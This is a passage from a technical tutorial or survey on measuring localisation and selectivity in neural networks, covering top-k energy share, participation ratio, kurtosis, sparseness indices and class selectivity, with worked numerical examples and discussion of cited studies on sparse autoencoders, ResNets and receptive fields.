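It also helps to report how many entries are needed to reach a given share, which can be read from the same curve. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) reports this count at a 90% threshold, alongside the cumulative share and the participation ratio. For the clean patches, the count is 33 pixels for the 6 by 6, 58 for the 8 by 8 and 177 for the 14 by 14, so it doesn't saturate. However, a 90% threshold is sensitive to faint weights. With the background of 0.1, the count for the 6 by 6 patch rises from 33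 to 350, while the count at a 50% threshold rises only from 18 to 22. Reporting both counts shows whether a feature has a compact core, a long tail or both.

A layer's mean top-k energy share can hide differences between its units. If half the units score 1 and half score 0.1, the mean is 0.55, the same as if every unit scored 0.55. In Ingrosso and Goldt's network, about half the units localised and the rest formed waves, so a histogram of scores would show the two groups.

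### Energy and variance explained

The energies of pixel weights sum to the total energy because the pixel axes are perpendicular. Sparse autoencoder features generally are not perpendicular, so their energies need not sum this way. Honarvar faces the same problem when splitting the changes in a network's parameters during training into "modes", directions along which many parameters move together, and computing the energy of each mode's effect on the output. For a small network learning a sine curve, about four modes held 90% of this energy after 10,000 epochs. But the modes' effects are not perpendicular and can reinforce or cancel each other, so Honarvar warns that these shares are not fractions of explained variance and tests separately how well the leading modes reproduce the output.

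When feature contributions overlap, the top-$k$ energy share can misrepresent how much of the activation the top $k$ features recover. For example, the contributions $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$ each have an energy of 1, so each holds half the total, but their sum, $(0.2, 0.6)$, has an energy of only 0.4. Keeping only the first contribution leaves an error with an energy of 1, which is worse than the 0.4 left by keeping neither. For overlapping features, it is therefore better to rebuild the activation from the top $k$ features and measure how much of its variance they recover.

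### Energy and meaning in a name-tracking task

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The prompts all follow one template, such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", and the correct next word is the name that appears only once, here Mary. The names came from a pool of sixteen, and the places and objects varied too. Munigety recorded the 768 numbers in the model's residual stream at layer 9, at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to predict the name. A sparse autoencoder trained on 2,000 such prompts rewrote these numbers in terms of 1,024 features, of which about 87 were active on an average prompt. (The paper calls this a fourfold expansion, but 1,024 is only a third more than 768.)

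For each of 500 new prompts, Munigety kept the $K$ most strongly active features, set the others to zero and rebuilt the activation. The representation is highly concentrated by the standards of this section, since the top feature explained 25% of the variance, the top ten explained 84% and the top twenty explained 95%.

Munigety then repeated the test with only the name-selective features, whose average activation is much higher when a particular name is the answer than when it is the repeated name. The most selective feature explained 3.4% of the variance, the top ten explained 21.2%, and all fifteen explained 30.7%. The features that had an interpretation therefore left more than two-thirds of the variance unexplained, even though the task is entirely about names. Munigety suggested that the rest may encode the place, the object or the sentence structure, but did not identify what the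 other features respond to.

The gap between 95% and 30.7% exaggerates the difference, because the twenty strongest features are selected afresh for every prompt, while the fifteen name features are a fixed list. Each name feature fires strongly mainly when its own name is the answer, so probably only one or two do so on any given prompt. 30.7% is not small compared with the 25% that the single strongest feature explains. A fairer comparison would use a fixed list of the fifteen features with the highest average activation.

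The list of name features is also incomplete. When Munigety tried eight names from outside the pool, the three features that fired most strongly had not ranked as selective for any of the original names. Some of the remaining variance may therefore relate to names. The top-K curve cannot show how much, because it would look the same if all twenty of its features encoded places.

The name features accounted for a large share of the variance, but the model could usually pick the right name without them. When Munigety removed all fifteen at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98.4% of prompts, and its average score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one by 3.33, down from 3.71. Removing a single name feature lowered this margin by 0.67 on average when its own name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. Among the ten features tested individually, the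 more selective ones tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56), but ten features from one small autoencoder are too few to establish a general pattern.

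## Measuring effective support by the participation ratio

Unlike the top-k energy share, the effective support needs no cut-off. For a vector with entries $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and energies $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^4} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If $m$ entries all have size $c$ and the rest are zero, the numerator is $(mc^2)^2$ and the denominator is $mc^4$, so the participation ratio is $m$. The 6 by 6 patch from the previous section therefore scores 36 and the 8 by 8 patch scores 64, although both have a top-decile share of 1. With a faint background of 0.1 outside the patch, the scores rise to 52 and 79. The smaller patch still correctly scores as more concentrated, whereas by top-decile share the larger patch appeared more concentrated.

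The inverse participation ratio, $\sum p_i^2$, is the probability of drawing the same entry twice in two random draws, where the chance of drawing each entry equals its energy. For the 6 by 6 patch it is 1/36, as for any 36 equally likely options. Political scientists apply the participation ratio formula to vote shares to count the effective number of parties in a country.

The inverse participation ratio is more sensitive to changes in small patches than in large ones. Halving a patch from 784 pixels to 392 raises it by about 0.001, while halving a patch from two pixels to one raises it by 0.5. Hurley and Rickard saw this effect when they increased the proportion of zeros in a list of zeros and ones. The score hardly moved until the list was almost all zeros. Most of the early narrowing during training can therefore be hard to see in a plot of the inverse participation ratio, but it would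 be visible in a plot of effective support on a logarithmic axis.

### From vibrating atoms to weights

Physicists usually trace the participation ratio to *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica* (1970), in which Bell and Dean computed how the atoms in silica glass vibrate. Each mode of vibration gives every atom a displacement, so counting the atoms that take part in a mode is like counting the pixels a unit uses. They found that vibrations in the glass were generally less extended than the wave-like modes of a perfect crystal, and most localised at high frequencies and near the edges of frequency bands.

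Later physics papers usually divide the participation ratio by the number of particles. *Continuum limit of the vibrational properties of amorphous solids* (2017) counts a mode as localised when the result is below 0.01, that is, when fewer than 1% of the particles take part. This threshold would be too strict for the digit unit, because 1% of 784 pixels is about eight, so even the 6 by 6 patch would not count as localised.

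A more useful reference value is 2/3, which *Boson peak, elasticity, and glass transition temperature in polymer glasses* (2019) gives for an ideal sine wave. The average of $\cos^2$ is 1/2 and the average of $\cos^4$ is 3/8, so the ratio is $(1/2)^2/(3/8)$. This is why the cosine on a row of 28 pixels had a participation ratio of 18.7. A wave running in one direction across the whole digit image has an effective support of about 523 pixels, and a horizontal wave multiplied by a vertical one has about 348.

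Atoms move in three dimensions, so physicists sum each atom's three squared displacements before applying the formula. Colour images need the same step because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue weight. If a unit uses 36 pixels equally in all three colours, the formula gives 108 when applied to the separate weights, but 36 if the squared weights are first summed within each pixel.

### Kurtosis, entropy and sparseness

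Effective support is closely related to kurtosis, the measure of tail heaviness. Without subtracting the mean, the kurtosis of the weights is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2} = \frac{n}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

*Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) lists this version among common sparsity functions. Hurley and Rickard use the name "kurtosis" for the same ratio without the factor $n$, which makes it the inverse participation ratio. Statistical software usually subtracts the mean from the weights first, and often subtracts 3 from the result. For a 10 by 10 patch of equal weights on 784 pixels, the uncentred kurtosis is 7.84, which gives the correct effective support of 100. The centred kurtosis is 5.99, which would give 131, and the excess kurtosis is 2.99, which would give 263. For random weights drawn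 from a bell curve, $\kappa$ is close to 3, so the effective support is close to $n/3$. *Sparse random matrices and vibrational spectra of amorphous solids* (2011) reports the same fraction as a limit for vibrations in a random-matrix model.

Effective support is also the exponential of an entropy. The Rényi entropy of order 2 is $H_2 = -\ln \sum p_i^2$, so $N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H_2}$. The exponential of Shannon entropy, which is the Rényi entropy of order 1, gives another effective number that is never smaller than $N_{\text{eff}}$, because a lower order gives more influence to small entries.

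Neuroscientists often use the Treves–Rolls sparseness, which was designed for firing rates $r_1, \dots, r_n$:

$$a = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2}$$

Firing rates are never negative, but weights can be, so applying the formula to weights requires absolute values. The result is the L1/L2 participation ratio divided by $n$, and low values mean a sparse vector. The Hoyer index also uses absolute values, but it runs from 0 when they are all equal to 1 when only one is nonzero:

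$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert w\rVert_1/\lVert w\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

For long vectors it is roughly $1 - \sqrt{a}$.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied the Hoyer index to ResNet-50. They estimated each channel's contribution to the network's score for its top class, using a method whose contributions add up to that score. In every layer, the contributions were sparser across channels than the activations were, and the contributions became sparser with depth.

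The layers of ResNet-50 also get wider with depth, from 256 channels to 2,048 at the outputs of its blocks, which affects the index. If 25 channels contributed equally and the others not at all, the index would be 0.73 in the narrowest of these layers and 0.91 in the widest. If instead a tenth of the channels in each layer contributed equally and the others not at all, it would fall slightly, from 0.73 to 0.70. The increase that Melander and colleagues found therefore suggests that a smaller fraction of channels contributes in later layers, but the number that contribute may not have fallen.

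### Two vectors that the measures rank differently

Vectors A and B have 100 entries each. Vector A has ten energies of 0.1 and ninety of zero. Vector B has one energy of 0.5, and the other half of its energy is spread evenly over the remaining 99 entries. The top ten entries of B hold $0.5 + 9 \times 0.5/99$, or about 0.55, of its energy. The squared energies of B add up to $0.25 + 0.25/99$, so its effective support is 3.96.

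| Measure | Computed from | Vector A | Vector B | More localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-decile share | Squares | 1 | 0.55 | A |
| Effective support | Squares | 10 | 3.96 | B |
| Uncentred kurtosis | Squares | 10 | 25.3 | B |
| Exponential of Shannon entropy | Squares | 10 | 19.9 | A |
| Treves–Rolls sparseness | Absolute values | 0.10 | 0.60 | A |
| Hoyer index | Absolute values | 0.76 | 0.25 | A |
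| Gini index | Absolute values | 0.90 | 0.08 | A |

Using absolute values instead of squares reverses the ranking of A and B. B's participation ratio is 3.96 when computed from energies and 60 when computed from absolute values, while A's is 10 either way. A paper that reports only "the participation ratio" could therefore call either vector more localised.

Effective support favours B because the formula squares the energies, so the largest entry supplies 99% of $\sum p_i^2$. Spreading the remaining half of the energy over 9,999 entries instead of 99 would raise the effective support only from 3.96 to 4.00.

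Which ranking is more useful depends on what the score is for. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, an entry's energy is its share of the variance of the unit's weighted sum. Ten inputs then explain all of A's variation, whereas half of B's comes from one input and half from all the others. A is better for someone who wants a short, complete list of inputs, and B is better for someone looking for a single dominant input.

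Despite this disagreement, one score does limit the other. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of a sum of $k$ numbers is at most $k$ times the sum of their squares. Applied to the $k$ largest energies, this gives

$$S_k^2 \le k\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}^2 \le k\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^2 = \frac{k}{N_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S_k \le \sqrt{\frac{k}{N_{\text{eff}}}}$$

For a digit unit with an effective support of 312 pixels, the top-decile share cannot exceed $\sqrt{78/312}$, or 0.5. Conversely, a top-decile share of 0.9 means that the effective support is at most $78/0.9^2$, or about 96 pixels. The bound places no limit on the share when the effective support is smaller than $k$, as it is for B. A low effective support guarantees only that the largest energy is at least $1/N_{\text{eff}}$, which is about 0.25 for B.

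Reporting the largest energy $p_{(1)}$ alongside the effective support removes much of the ambiguity, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ must lie between $1/p_{(1)}$ and $1/p_{(1)}^2$. When the largest energy is 0.5, an effective support of 2 means two equal entries, and a value near 4 means one large entry and a long tail of small ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, encountered the same ambiguity when re-examining a claim that language models' metaphors about time form just two clusters. They collected 750 responses from 15 models and had another language model label what each response compared time to. Among the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river and no second comparison was dominant, so the pattern resembled vector B rather than two equal groups. Yet the effective number of comparisons,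 calculated as the exponential of Shannon entropy, was 1.86, which alone would seem to support the claim of two clusters.

### The six criteria for sparsity

Hurley and Rickard test sparsity measures against six criteria, four of which come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on wealth inequality. The table lists their results for the inverse participation ratio, the Hoyer index and the Gini index, each computed from the absolute values of the entries.

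| Criterion | Requirement | Inverse participation ratio | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving an amount from a larger entry to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Scaling | Multiplying all entries by a positive number changes nothing | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same positive amount to every entry lowers sparsity, unless all are equal | Meets | Meets | Meets |
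| Cloning | Duplicating every entry changes nothing | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| Bill Gates | Once an entry is large enough, enlarging it further raises sparsity | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Babies | Adding zeros raises sparsity | Fails | Meets | Meets |

The inverse participation ratio does poorly here, but its failures are easy to fix. Hurley and Rickard's counterexample for Robin Hood starts with the entries 0.3, 1 and 2 and moves 0.01 from the 1 to the 0.3. The inverse participation ratio should fall, but it rises from 0.656 to 0.659. Moving size from a larger entry to a smaller one reduces the total energy, so the unchanged entry of 2 then has a larger share of it. The inverse participation ratio always falls if we instead move energy and keep the total fixed.

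The inverse participation ratio fails Cloning and Babies because it does not adjust for the length of the vector. Duplicating every entry halves it, and adding zeros leaves it unchanged. Multiplying it by $n$ gives the uncentred kurtosis, which meets both criteria. As a function of the energies, the uncentred kurtosis meets all six criteria. The last to check is Rising Tide, which holds because adding a constant to every energy raises their mean but not their variance, so the relative spread falls.

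The table is therefore a weak reason to prefer the Gini index over effective support. Hurley and Rickard's conclusion that only Gini meets all six criteria depends on applying the criteria to absolute values and on leaving out the factor $n$. They also wrongly mark the plain L2/L1 ratio as failing Rising Tide, while marking the Hoyer index as meeting it, although the two rank vectors of equal length identically. On their test pair, adding 0.5 to each entry of (1, 3, 5) lowers the ratio from 0.657 to 0.637, as the criterion requires.

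The Gini index also has more than one version. Pastor and colleagues use a formula that fails Cloning. It gives 0.20 for the vector 3, −1, 1, 1 and 0.22 after every entry is duplicated, whereas Hurley and Rickard's formula gives 0.25 both times. The difference disappears for long vectors but matters for short ones, such as the nine weights of a 3 by 3 kernel.

### Ten scattered pixels and ten adjacent ones

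Hurley and Rickard assume that shuffling the entries of a vector should not change its sparsity. This makes sense when the entries have no natural order, as with the units of a layer, but pixels have positions. Every measure in the two tables above gives ten equal weights the same score whether they form a block or are scattered across the image.

A simple remedy is to measure how far the energy lies from its centre. If $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the position of pixel $i$ as a row and column, then

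$$\bar{\mathbf{r}} = \sum_i p_i \mathbf{r}_i, \qquad R = \sqrt{\sum_i p_i \lVert \mathbf{r}_i - \bar{\mathbf{r}} \rVert^2}$$

A block of 2 by 5 equal weights has a spread $R$ of 1.5 pixels. Ten pixels scattered at random over the digit image typically have a spread of about 11, almost the same as that of the whole image.

This spread is sensitive to faint weights far from the centre. A clean 6 by 6 patch in the middle of the image has a spread of 2.4, but a background of 0.1 raises it to 5.3. Replacing $p_i$ with $p_i^2/\sum_j p_j^2$ in both formulas brings the spread back to 2.5. Even then, a unit with two compact patches far apart would have a large spread, so it helps to look at a sample of the weight images too.

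The pair-counting width from the previous section also takes position into account. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it on networks where every hidden unit initially connects to every pixel, trained on small versions of ImageNet photographs. They removed the smallest 30% of the remaining weights in each of ten rounds, 97.2% in total, and retrained the networks between rounds. The surviving connections of many units formed compact patches. Removing the same total in a single step gave noisier, wider patches, and removing weights at random gave much less local structure than either.

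Effective support could not have distinguished these methods if each left the same number of connections in the first layer. A map of surviving connections contains only ones and zeros, so its effective support is the number of ones. The average per unit would therefore be the same whether the connections formed compact patches or were scattered at random.

### How networks come to have localised weights

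Ingrosso and Goldt found both localised and wave-like units in a network that started from independent random weights and whose design did not favour neighbouring pixels. The localised patches together covered the image, and they resembled the filters a convolutional network learned on the same task.

Ingrosso and Goldt made each image by passing a smooth random pattern through a function that levels off at both ends. The function's gain controls how strongly it pushes pixels towards two extreme values. High gain produces sharp edges, while low gain leaves the pixels close to a Gaussian distribution. The control images were blurrier and exactly Gaussian, but had the same correlations between pairs of pixels as the originals. The inverse participation ratio stayed near zero throughout training on them, so these correlations cannot explain the localised weights.

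In a smaller network with 400 inputs arranged in a line, a theory that treats the units' weighted sums as Gaussian predicted the test error accurately early in training. Its predictions began to fail around the time the inverse participation ratio rose.

To find the cause, Ingrosso and Goldt studied a single unit with a simplified activation function. Leaving out the average over classes, its weights change during training according to

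$$\frac{d\mathbf{w}}{dt} = \alpha\, C\mathbf{w} + \beta\, \Delta T(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{w})$$

Here $C$ is the covariance of the pixels, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are coefficients, with $\alpha$ varying with the weights. The fourth-order cumulant $\Delta T$ describes how groups of four pixels vary together beyond what their pairwise correlations explain, and is zero for Gaussian data. The weights became more localised as the gain increased when both terms were present, but did not localise at any gain with only the first term, so the cumulant causes localisation in this model.

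*Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* simplifies the explanation further, to the distribution of values at a single pixel. For one ReLU unit early in training, the paper derives

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{d\mathbf{w}}{dt} \approx \varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 \mathbf{w}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma_1 \mathbf{w}}}\right) - (\Sigma_0 + \Sigma_1)\mathbf{w}$$

where $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the pixel covariances of the two classes, $\tau$ sets the time scale, and the function $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately. The second term mainly limits the size of the weights, while $\varphi$ determines their shape. If $\varphi$ grows faster than a straight line, a neighbourhood with slightly larger weights grows faster than the rest and becomes a peak. If it grows more slowly, the weights become flat or wave-like. Negative excess kurtosis in the pixel values produces the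 faster growth. Pixels that only take the values −1 and 1, with equal probability, have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible, and favour localisation most strongly.

In simulations, when the excess kurtosis was clearly negative, the inverse participation ratio was close to its maximum of 1, and when the kurtosis was positive, the ratio was nearly zero. For data with only two pixel values, the equation predicted the exact position of the peak in 26 of 28 runs. The data have the same statistics at every position, so the starting weights must determine where the peak forms.

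This research involves three kurtoses, which need not move together. The kurtosis of the weights is $n/N_{\text{eff}}$, so it is high for a localised unit by definition. The kurtosis of the pixel values must be low for localisation to occur in this model. The kurtosis of the unit's weighted sum over many images does not reliably indicate localisation. It fell below the Gaussian value of 3 as the weights localised in Ingrosso and Goldt's network, but rose above 3 in the pruned networks of Redman and colleagues. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* tested heavy-tailed data for which the kurtosis of the weighted sum is infinite, and the weights settled into a sine wave, which is not localised.

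The theory has been derived only for one unit and idealised data. With ten units and all weights trainable, data with an excess kurtosis of −1.17 produced some localised units and some slow waves. The training method also matters. Independent component analysis, which searches for directions along which the data look least Gaussian, found localised patterns in data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, where the theory predicts that the neural network would find none. The evidence for natural photographs comes from Redman and colleagues, who repeated their pruning on Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance as the photographs and found only diffuse connections.

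A higher inverse participation ratio may therefore reflect the images or the training method rather than the task, and it does not establish whether people find localised patches easier to understand than waves. Clipping or other nonlinear processing can change the images' pixel kurtosis, but shifting or rescaling all pixel values by the same amount does not. Two networks should therefore be compared on localisation only if their training images went through the same nonlinear steps.

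## Measuring class selectivity

The class selectivity index depends on labels, unlike the energy share and the participation ratio. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) based it on the indices that neurophysiologists use to describe what a brain cell responds to. The paper cites studies of direction selectivity in the visual cortex of macaques, the perception of motion, and learned visual categories in parietal cortex.

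An index of this kind typically compares two conditions. If a cell fires 30 times a second when a bar moves to the right and 10 times a second when it moves to the left, the difference divided by the sum is 20/40, or 0.5. Dividing by the sum removes the cell's overall firing rate, so a quiet cell and a busy one can get the same score. Morcos and colleagues kept this form but compared the preferred class with the average of all the others:

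$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest class-conditional mean and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean activation over the remaining classes.

### Computing the index

1. Run a labelled test set through the network and record the unit's activation on each image, after the nonlinearity (the function $\phi$).
2. If the unit is a convolutional channel, average its activations over all positions in the map, so that each image gives one number.
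3. Average these numbers over the images of each class.
4. Take the largest class mean as $\mu_{\max}$, and average the other class means to get $\mu_{-\max}$.
5. Divide the difference between the two by their sum.

Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 2.0 for 3s, 1.2 for 8s, 1.0 for 5s and 0.2 for each of the other seven digits. The means for the nine digits other than 3 add up to 3.6, so their average is 0.4 and the index is (2.0 − 0.4)/(2.0 + 0.4) = 1.6/2.4, or about 0.67.

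The index depends only on the ratio of the two means. It is 0.33 when the preferred class gets twice the average response of the others, 0.5 when it gets three times as much, 0.8 at nine times and 0.9 at nineteen times. Low values are common. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, report mean indices of 0.22 for ResNet20 and 0.35 for a version of VGG16, both trained normally on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A unit with an index of 0.22 responds about 1.6 times as strongly to its preferred class as to the others.

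Because the index is a ratio, multiplying all of a unit's activations by a positive constant leaves it unchanged. It therefore avoids the problem that rescaling causes for participation ratios over the units of a ReLU layer. Adding a constant, however, changes the index. If every activation of the digit unit rises by 1, the means become 3.0 and 1.4 and the index falls from 0.67 to 0.36, even though the unit separates the digits as well as before.

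Averaging over positions can hide a strong local response. Suppose a channel produces a 7 by 7 map with an activation of 0.2 everywhere, and images of one class raise a single position to 10. The average over the 49 positions is 0.4 for that class and 0.2 for the others, which gives an index of 0.33. Using the maximum of each map instead would give 9.8/10.2, or 0.96. Either choice is acceptable, but scores from the two can't be compared.

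The average over "the other classes" is also ambiguous when classes differ in size. Suppose the preferred class has a mean of 2, a second class has 900 images and a mean of 0.1, and a third has 100 images and a mean of 1. Weighting the two other classes equally gives an average of 0.55 and an index of 0.57. Weighting their 1,000 images equally gives an average of 0.19 and an index of 0.83. The two calculations agree on balanced test sets such as CIFAR-10's.

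A dead unit, one that never fires, has a mean of zero for every class, so the formula becomes 0/0. Leavitt and Morcos add $10^{-7}$ to the denominator, which makes the index 0. A dead unit then gets the same score as one that responds equally to every class, and a layer with many dead units gets a low average. When they trained ResNet20 with a term that rewarded selectivity, more units died as the reward got stronger. Excluding the dead units made the relationship between the strength of the reward and the average index more consistent. It is therefore best to exclude dead units from the average and report their number separately.

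### More classes give higher scores

Suppose a unit's mean activation is 1 for each of two classes and 0 for the rest. With $C$ classes, the average over the $C-1$ non-preferred classes is $1/(C-1)$, and the index simplifies to $(C-2)/C$. This is 0.80 with 10 classes and 0.998 with 1,000.

The two-condition index from neurophysiology does not have this problem, because it compares one condition with one other. In the class version, the second class has to share the average with all the classes that the unit ignores, and its weight shrinks as their number grows. For a unit that responds equally to $m$ classes and to no others, the index is

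$$\frac{C - m}{C + m - 2}$$

ImageNet, a collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes, includes more than 100 breeds of dog. A unit that responded equally to 100 of them and to nothing else would score 900/1,098, or 0.82, which is higher than the two-class unit's score on CIFAR-10.

An index of 0.8 on ImageNet is therefore much weaker evidence of a preference for one class than an index of 0.8 on CIFAR-10, and averages from the two datasets should not be plotted on the same axis. A simple safeguard is to also report the unit's second-highest class mean. For the two-class unit, this equals the highest mean, which shows that the unit does not prefer a single class.

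### Units that rarely fire, and units with negative activations

The index uses only averages, so it can't distinguish a unit that responds moderately to every image of a class from one that responds strongly to a few. This is why the unit in the first section that fired on only one in twenty images of a 3 gets a perfect score. Training that rewards a high index may produce such units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by counting the images that activated each unit. In ResNet18, more than 10% of units were inactive on at least half the images only when the reward was extremely strong. ResNet20 had more of these units, although at a moderate reward strength most of its units still responded to over 80% of the images. Reporting the fraction of images that activate a unit requires no new measurements, since the activations are already recorded.

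The index is also designed for activations that are never negative. If the preferred class has a mean of 0.2 and the others average −0.1, the formula gives 0.3/0.1, or 3, which is above the intended maximum of 1. If the means are 0.1 and −0.2, it gives −3, and if they are 0.1 and −0.1, the denominator is zero. Negative activations can occur when someone measures activations before the nonlinearity, scores a direction whose weights include negative numbers, or uses an activation function that can output negative values.

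One such function is the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. For networks with leaky ReLUs, Leavitt and Morcos subtracted the minimum activation before computing the index. This keeps the index between 0 and 1 but makes it depend on the lowest value in the data. With means of 0.2 and −0.1, a minimum of −0.3 gives an index of 0.43. If a single unusual image lowers the minimum to −2, the index falls to 0.07. When activations can be positive or negative, dividing the difference between the means by the standard deviation of the activations is safer, because adding a constant to the activations does not change the result.

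### What a low score can hide

Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would score low. As an extreme example, suppose a unit's means for ten classes run from 1.0 to 1.9 in steps of 0.1, and its activation on any image stays within 0.04 of the mean for that image's class. The non-preferred means average 1.4, so the index is 0.5/3.3, or 0.15. Yet someone who knew the ten means could identify every image's class from this unit's activation alone.

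Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class, including reductions that the index misses. With ten equally common classes, the uncertainty is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, and knowing the graded unit's activation removes all of it. A unit that fires on every image of one class and on nothing else has an index of 1, but knowing its activation removes only 0.47 bits, because it doesn't distinguish between the other nine classes.

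Class selectivity and mutual information can also move in opposite directions in real networks. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, a step that standardises each channel's values over small groups of training images. A large fraction of channels were highly selective in the networks trained without it. Batch normalisation substantially reduced selectivity but increased the channels' mutual information with the class. Someone who looked only at the selectivity index might wrongly conclude that batch normalisation made the channels less informative about class.

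Because activations are continuous, estimating mutual information usually involves sorting them into bins, and the result can depend on the bins and the number of images. Mutual information also does not identify a preferred class, so it is a poor basis for naming a unit.

### Entropy over the class means

Another way to use the class means is to divide each by their total, so that they add up to 1, and compute the entropy $H$ of the result. The selectivity is then

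$$1 - \frac{H}{\log C}$$

which is 0 when all class means are equal and 1 when only one is above zero. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this version for the 224 filters of a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The unit that responds equally to two classes scores 0.70 with 10 classes and 0.90 with 1,000, so the number of classes still matters, but less than it does for the class selectivity index. For the unit that responds to 100 of 1,000 classes, the entropy-based score is 0.33 instead of 0.82.

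The entropy-based score also depends on how responses are distributed among the non-preferred classes, so it is not just a stricter version of the class selectivity index. Suppose a unit's mean response is 1 for its preferred class and averages 0.1 across the other nine. The class selectivity index is then 0.82, however those nine responses are distributed. The entropy-based score is 0.70 if one of the nine has a mean of 0.9 and the rest are zero, but 0.25 if all nine have a mean of 0.1. It is therefore higher for a unit that responds almost equally to two classes than for one that responds ten times as strongly to one class as to any other. A high entropy-based score indicates that a unit responds to few classes, not necessarily that it clearly prefers one.

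Publishing the class means would let readers recompute either score. Chouman and colleagues give an example of a description that their system stores, for a first-layer filter with a selectivity of 0.16 and a mean activation of 0.128. The filter's three highest class means are 0.154 for cars, 0.142 for frogs and 0.138 for trucks. If the mean activation covers the same ten equally common classes, the entropy-based score can be at most about 0.03, whatever the other seven means are, so the 0.16 must come from a different formula or different data. The entropy-based formula also gives only one value per filter, so it cannot by itself rank the classes that a filter prefers.

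Both scores depend on class means alone, so both give a perfect 1 to the unit that fires on 5% of one class.

### Looking only at the strongest responses

Other measures are based on the images that activate a unit most, rather than on averages. Precision is the fraction of these images, often the top 60, that belong to the most common class among them. A precision of 1 means that they all show the same class, but the unit may not respond to other images of that class.

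The precision depends on how many images are in the list. Leavitt and Morcos used the top 1,000 for CIFAR-10, which is the number of test images in each class. In their example, a unit that responds to only ten images, all of cats, would have a class selectivity index of 1 but a precision of 0.11. The other 990 places go to images with an activation of zero, of which about a tenth are cats if ties are broken at random. The same unit would have a precision of about 0.25 with a list of 60, and 1 with a list of 10. Papers should therefore state the length of the list and how they handle ties.

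Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, count the classes in the list instead. They take the $N$ images that activate a unit most, weight each by its activation, and find the smallest number of classes, $M$, that accounts for a chosen share of the total. Their index is

$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

Rafegas and colleagues applied it to VGG-M, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with $N = 100$ and a share of 100%, so $M$ is the number of different classes among the top 100 images. More than half the units in the fifth convolutional layer scored above 0.6. A unit can score above 0.6 with 40 different classes among its top 100 images, which they consider very selective for a dataset with 1,000 classes. That is reasonable if the claim is that the unit does not respond to most classes, but it would not support calling the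 unit a detector of one class.

With a share of 100%, a class with one image counts as much as a class with many. A unit whose top 100 images include 61 of one class and one each of 39 others scores 0.61, and so does a unit whose top 100 are spread evenly over 40 classes. Lowering the share to 60% separates them if the images have similar activations, since the first unit then needs only one class and scores 1, while the second needs 24 and scores 0.77. The index also needs changes for small label sets. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so $M$ is at most 10 and no unit could score below 0.91.

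Despite these differences, the measures generally show class selectivity increasing with depth. Rafegas and colleagues found no class-selective units in the shallow layers of VGG-M, a small fraction in the third layer, and progressively more after that. Morcos and colleagues found that the class selectivity index rose with depth in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Units in early layers may still be selective for other properties, such as colour. On a separate colour index, about 40% of the units in VGG-M's first layer were colour-selective, compared with about 20% in deeper layers.

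### Ranking units by surprise

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, define a unit's selectivity by comparing it with the other units in the same network. (A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one concept, such as one's grandmother.) For each concept, they compute its mutual information with every unit, then find the fraction of units whose mutual information is at least as high as that of the unit being scored. The unit's surprisal for that concept is the negative logarithm of this fraction, so the top-ranked unit has the highest surprisal. The unit's selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts.

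Knauer and Rodner applied this to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, using emergency patients' records as data and diagnosis codes as concepts. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a unit associated with congenital malformations when the model predicted transfers to intensive care. Its surprisal was 6.13, which means it ranked fifth of 2,304 units in how much information it carried about these diagnoses. Most units were neither salient nor selective for any code. Knauer and Rodner also derived the values that chance would produce, and the best pairs of units and concepts exceeded them in two of the four prediction tasks.

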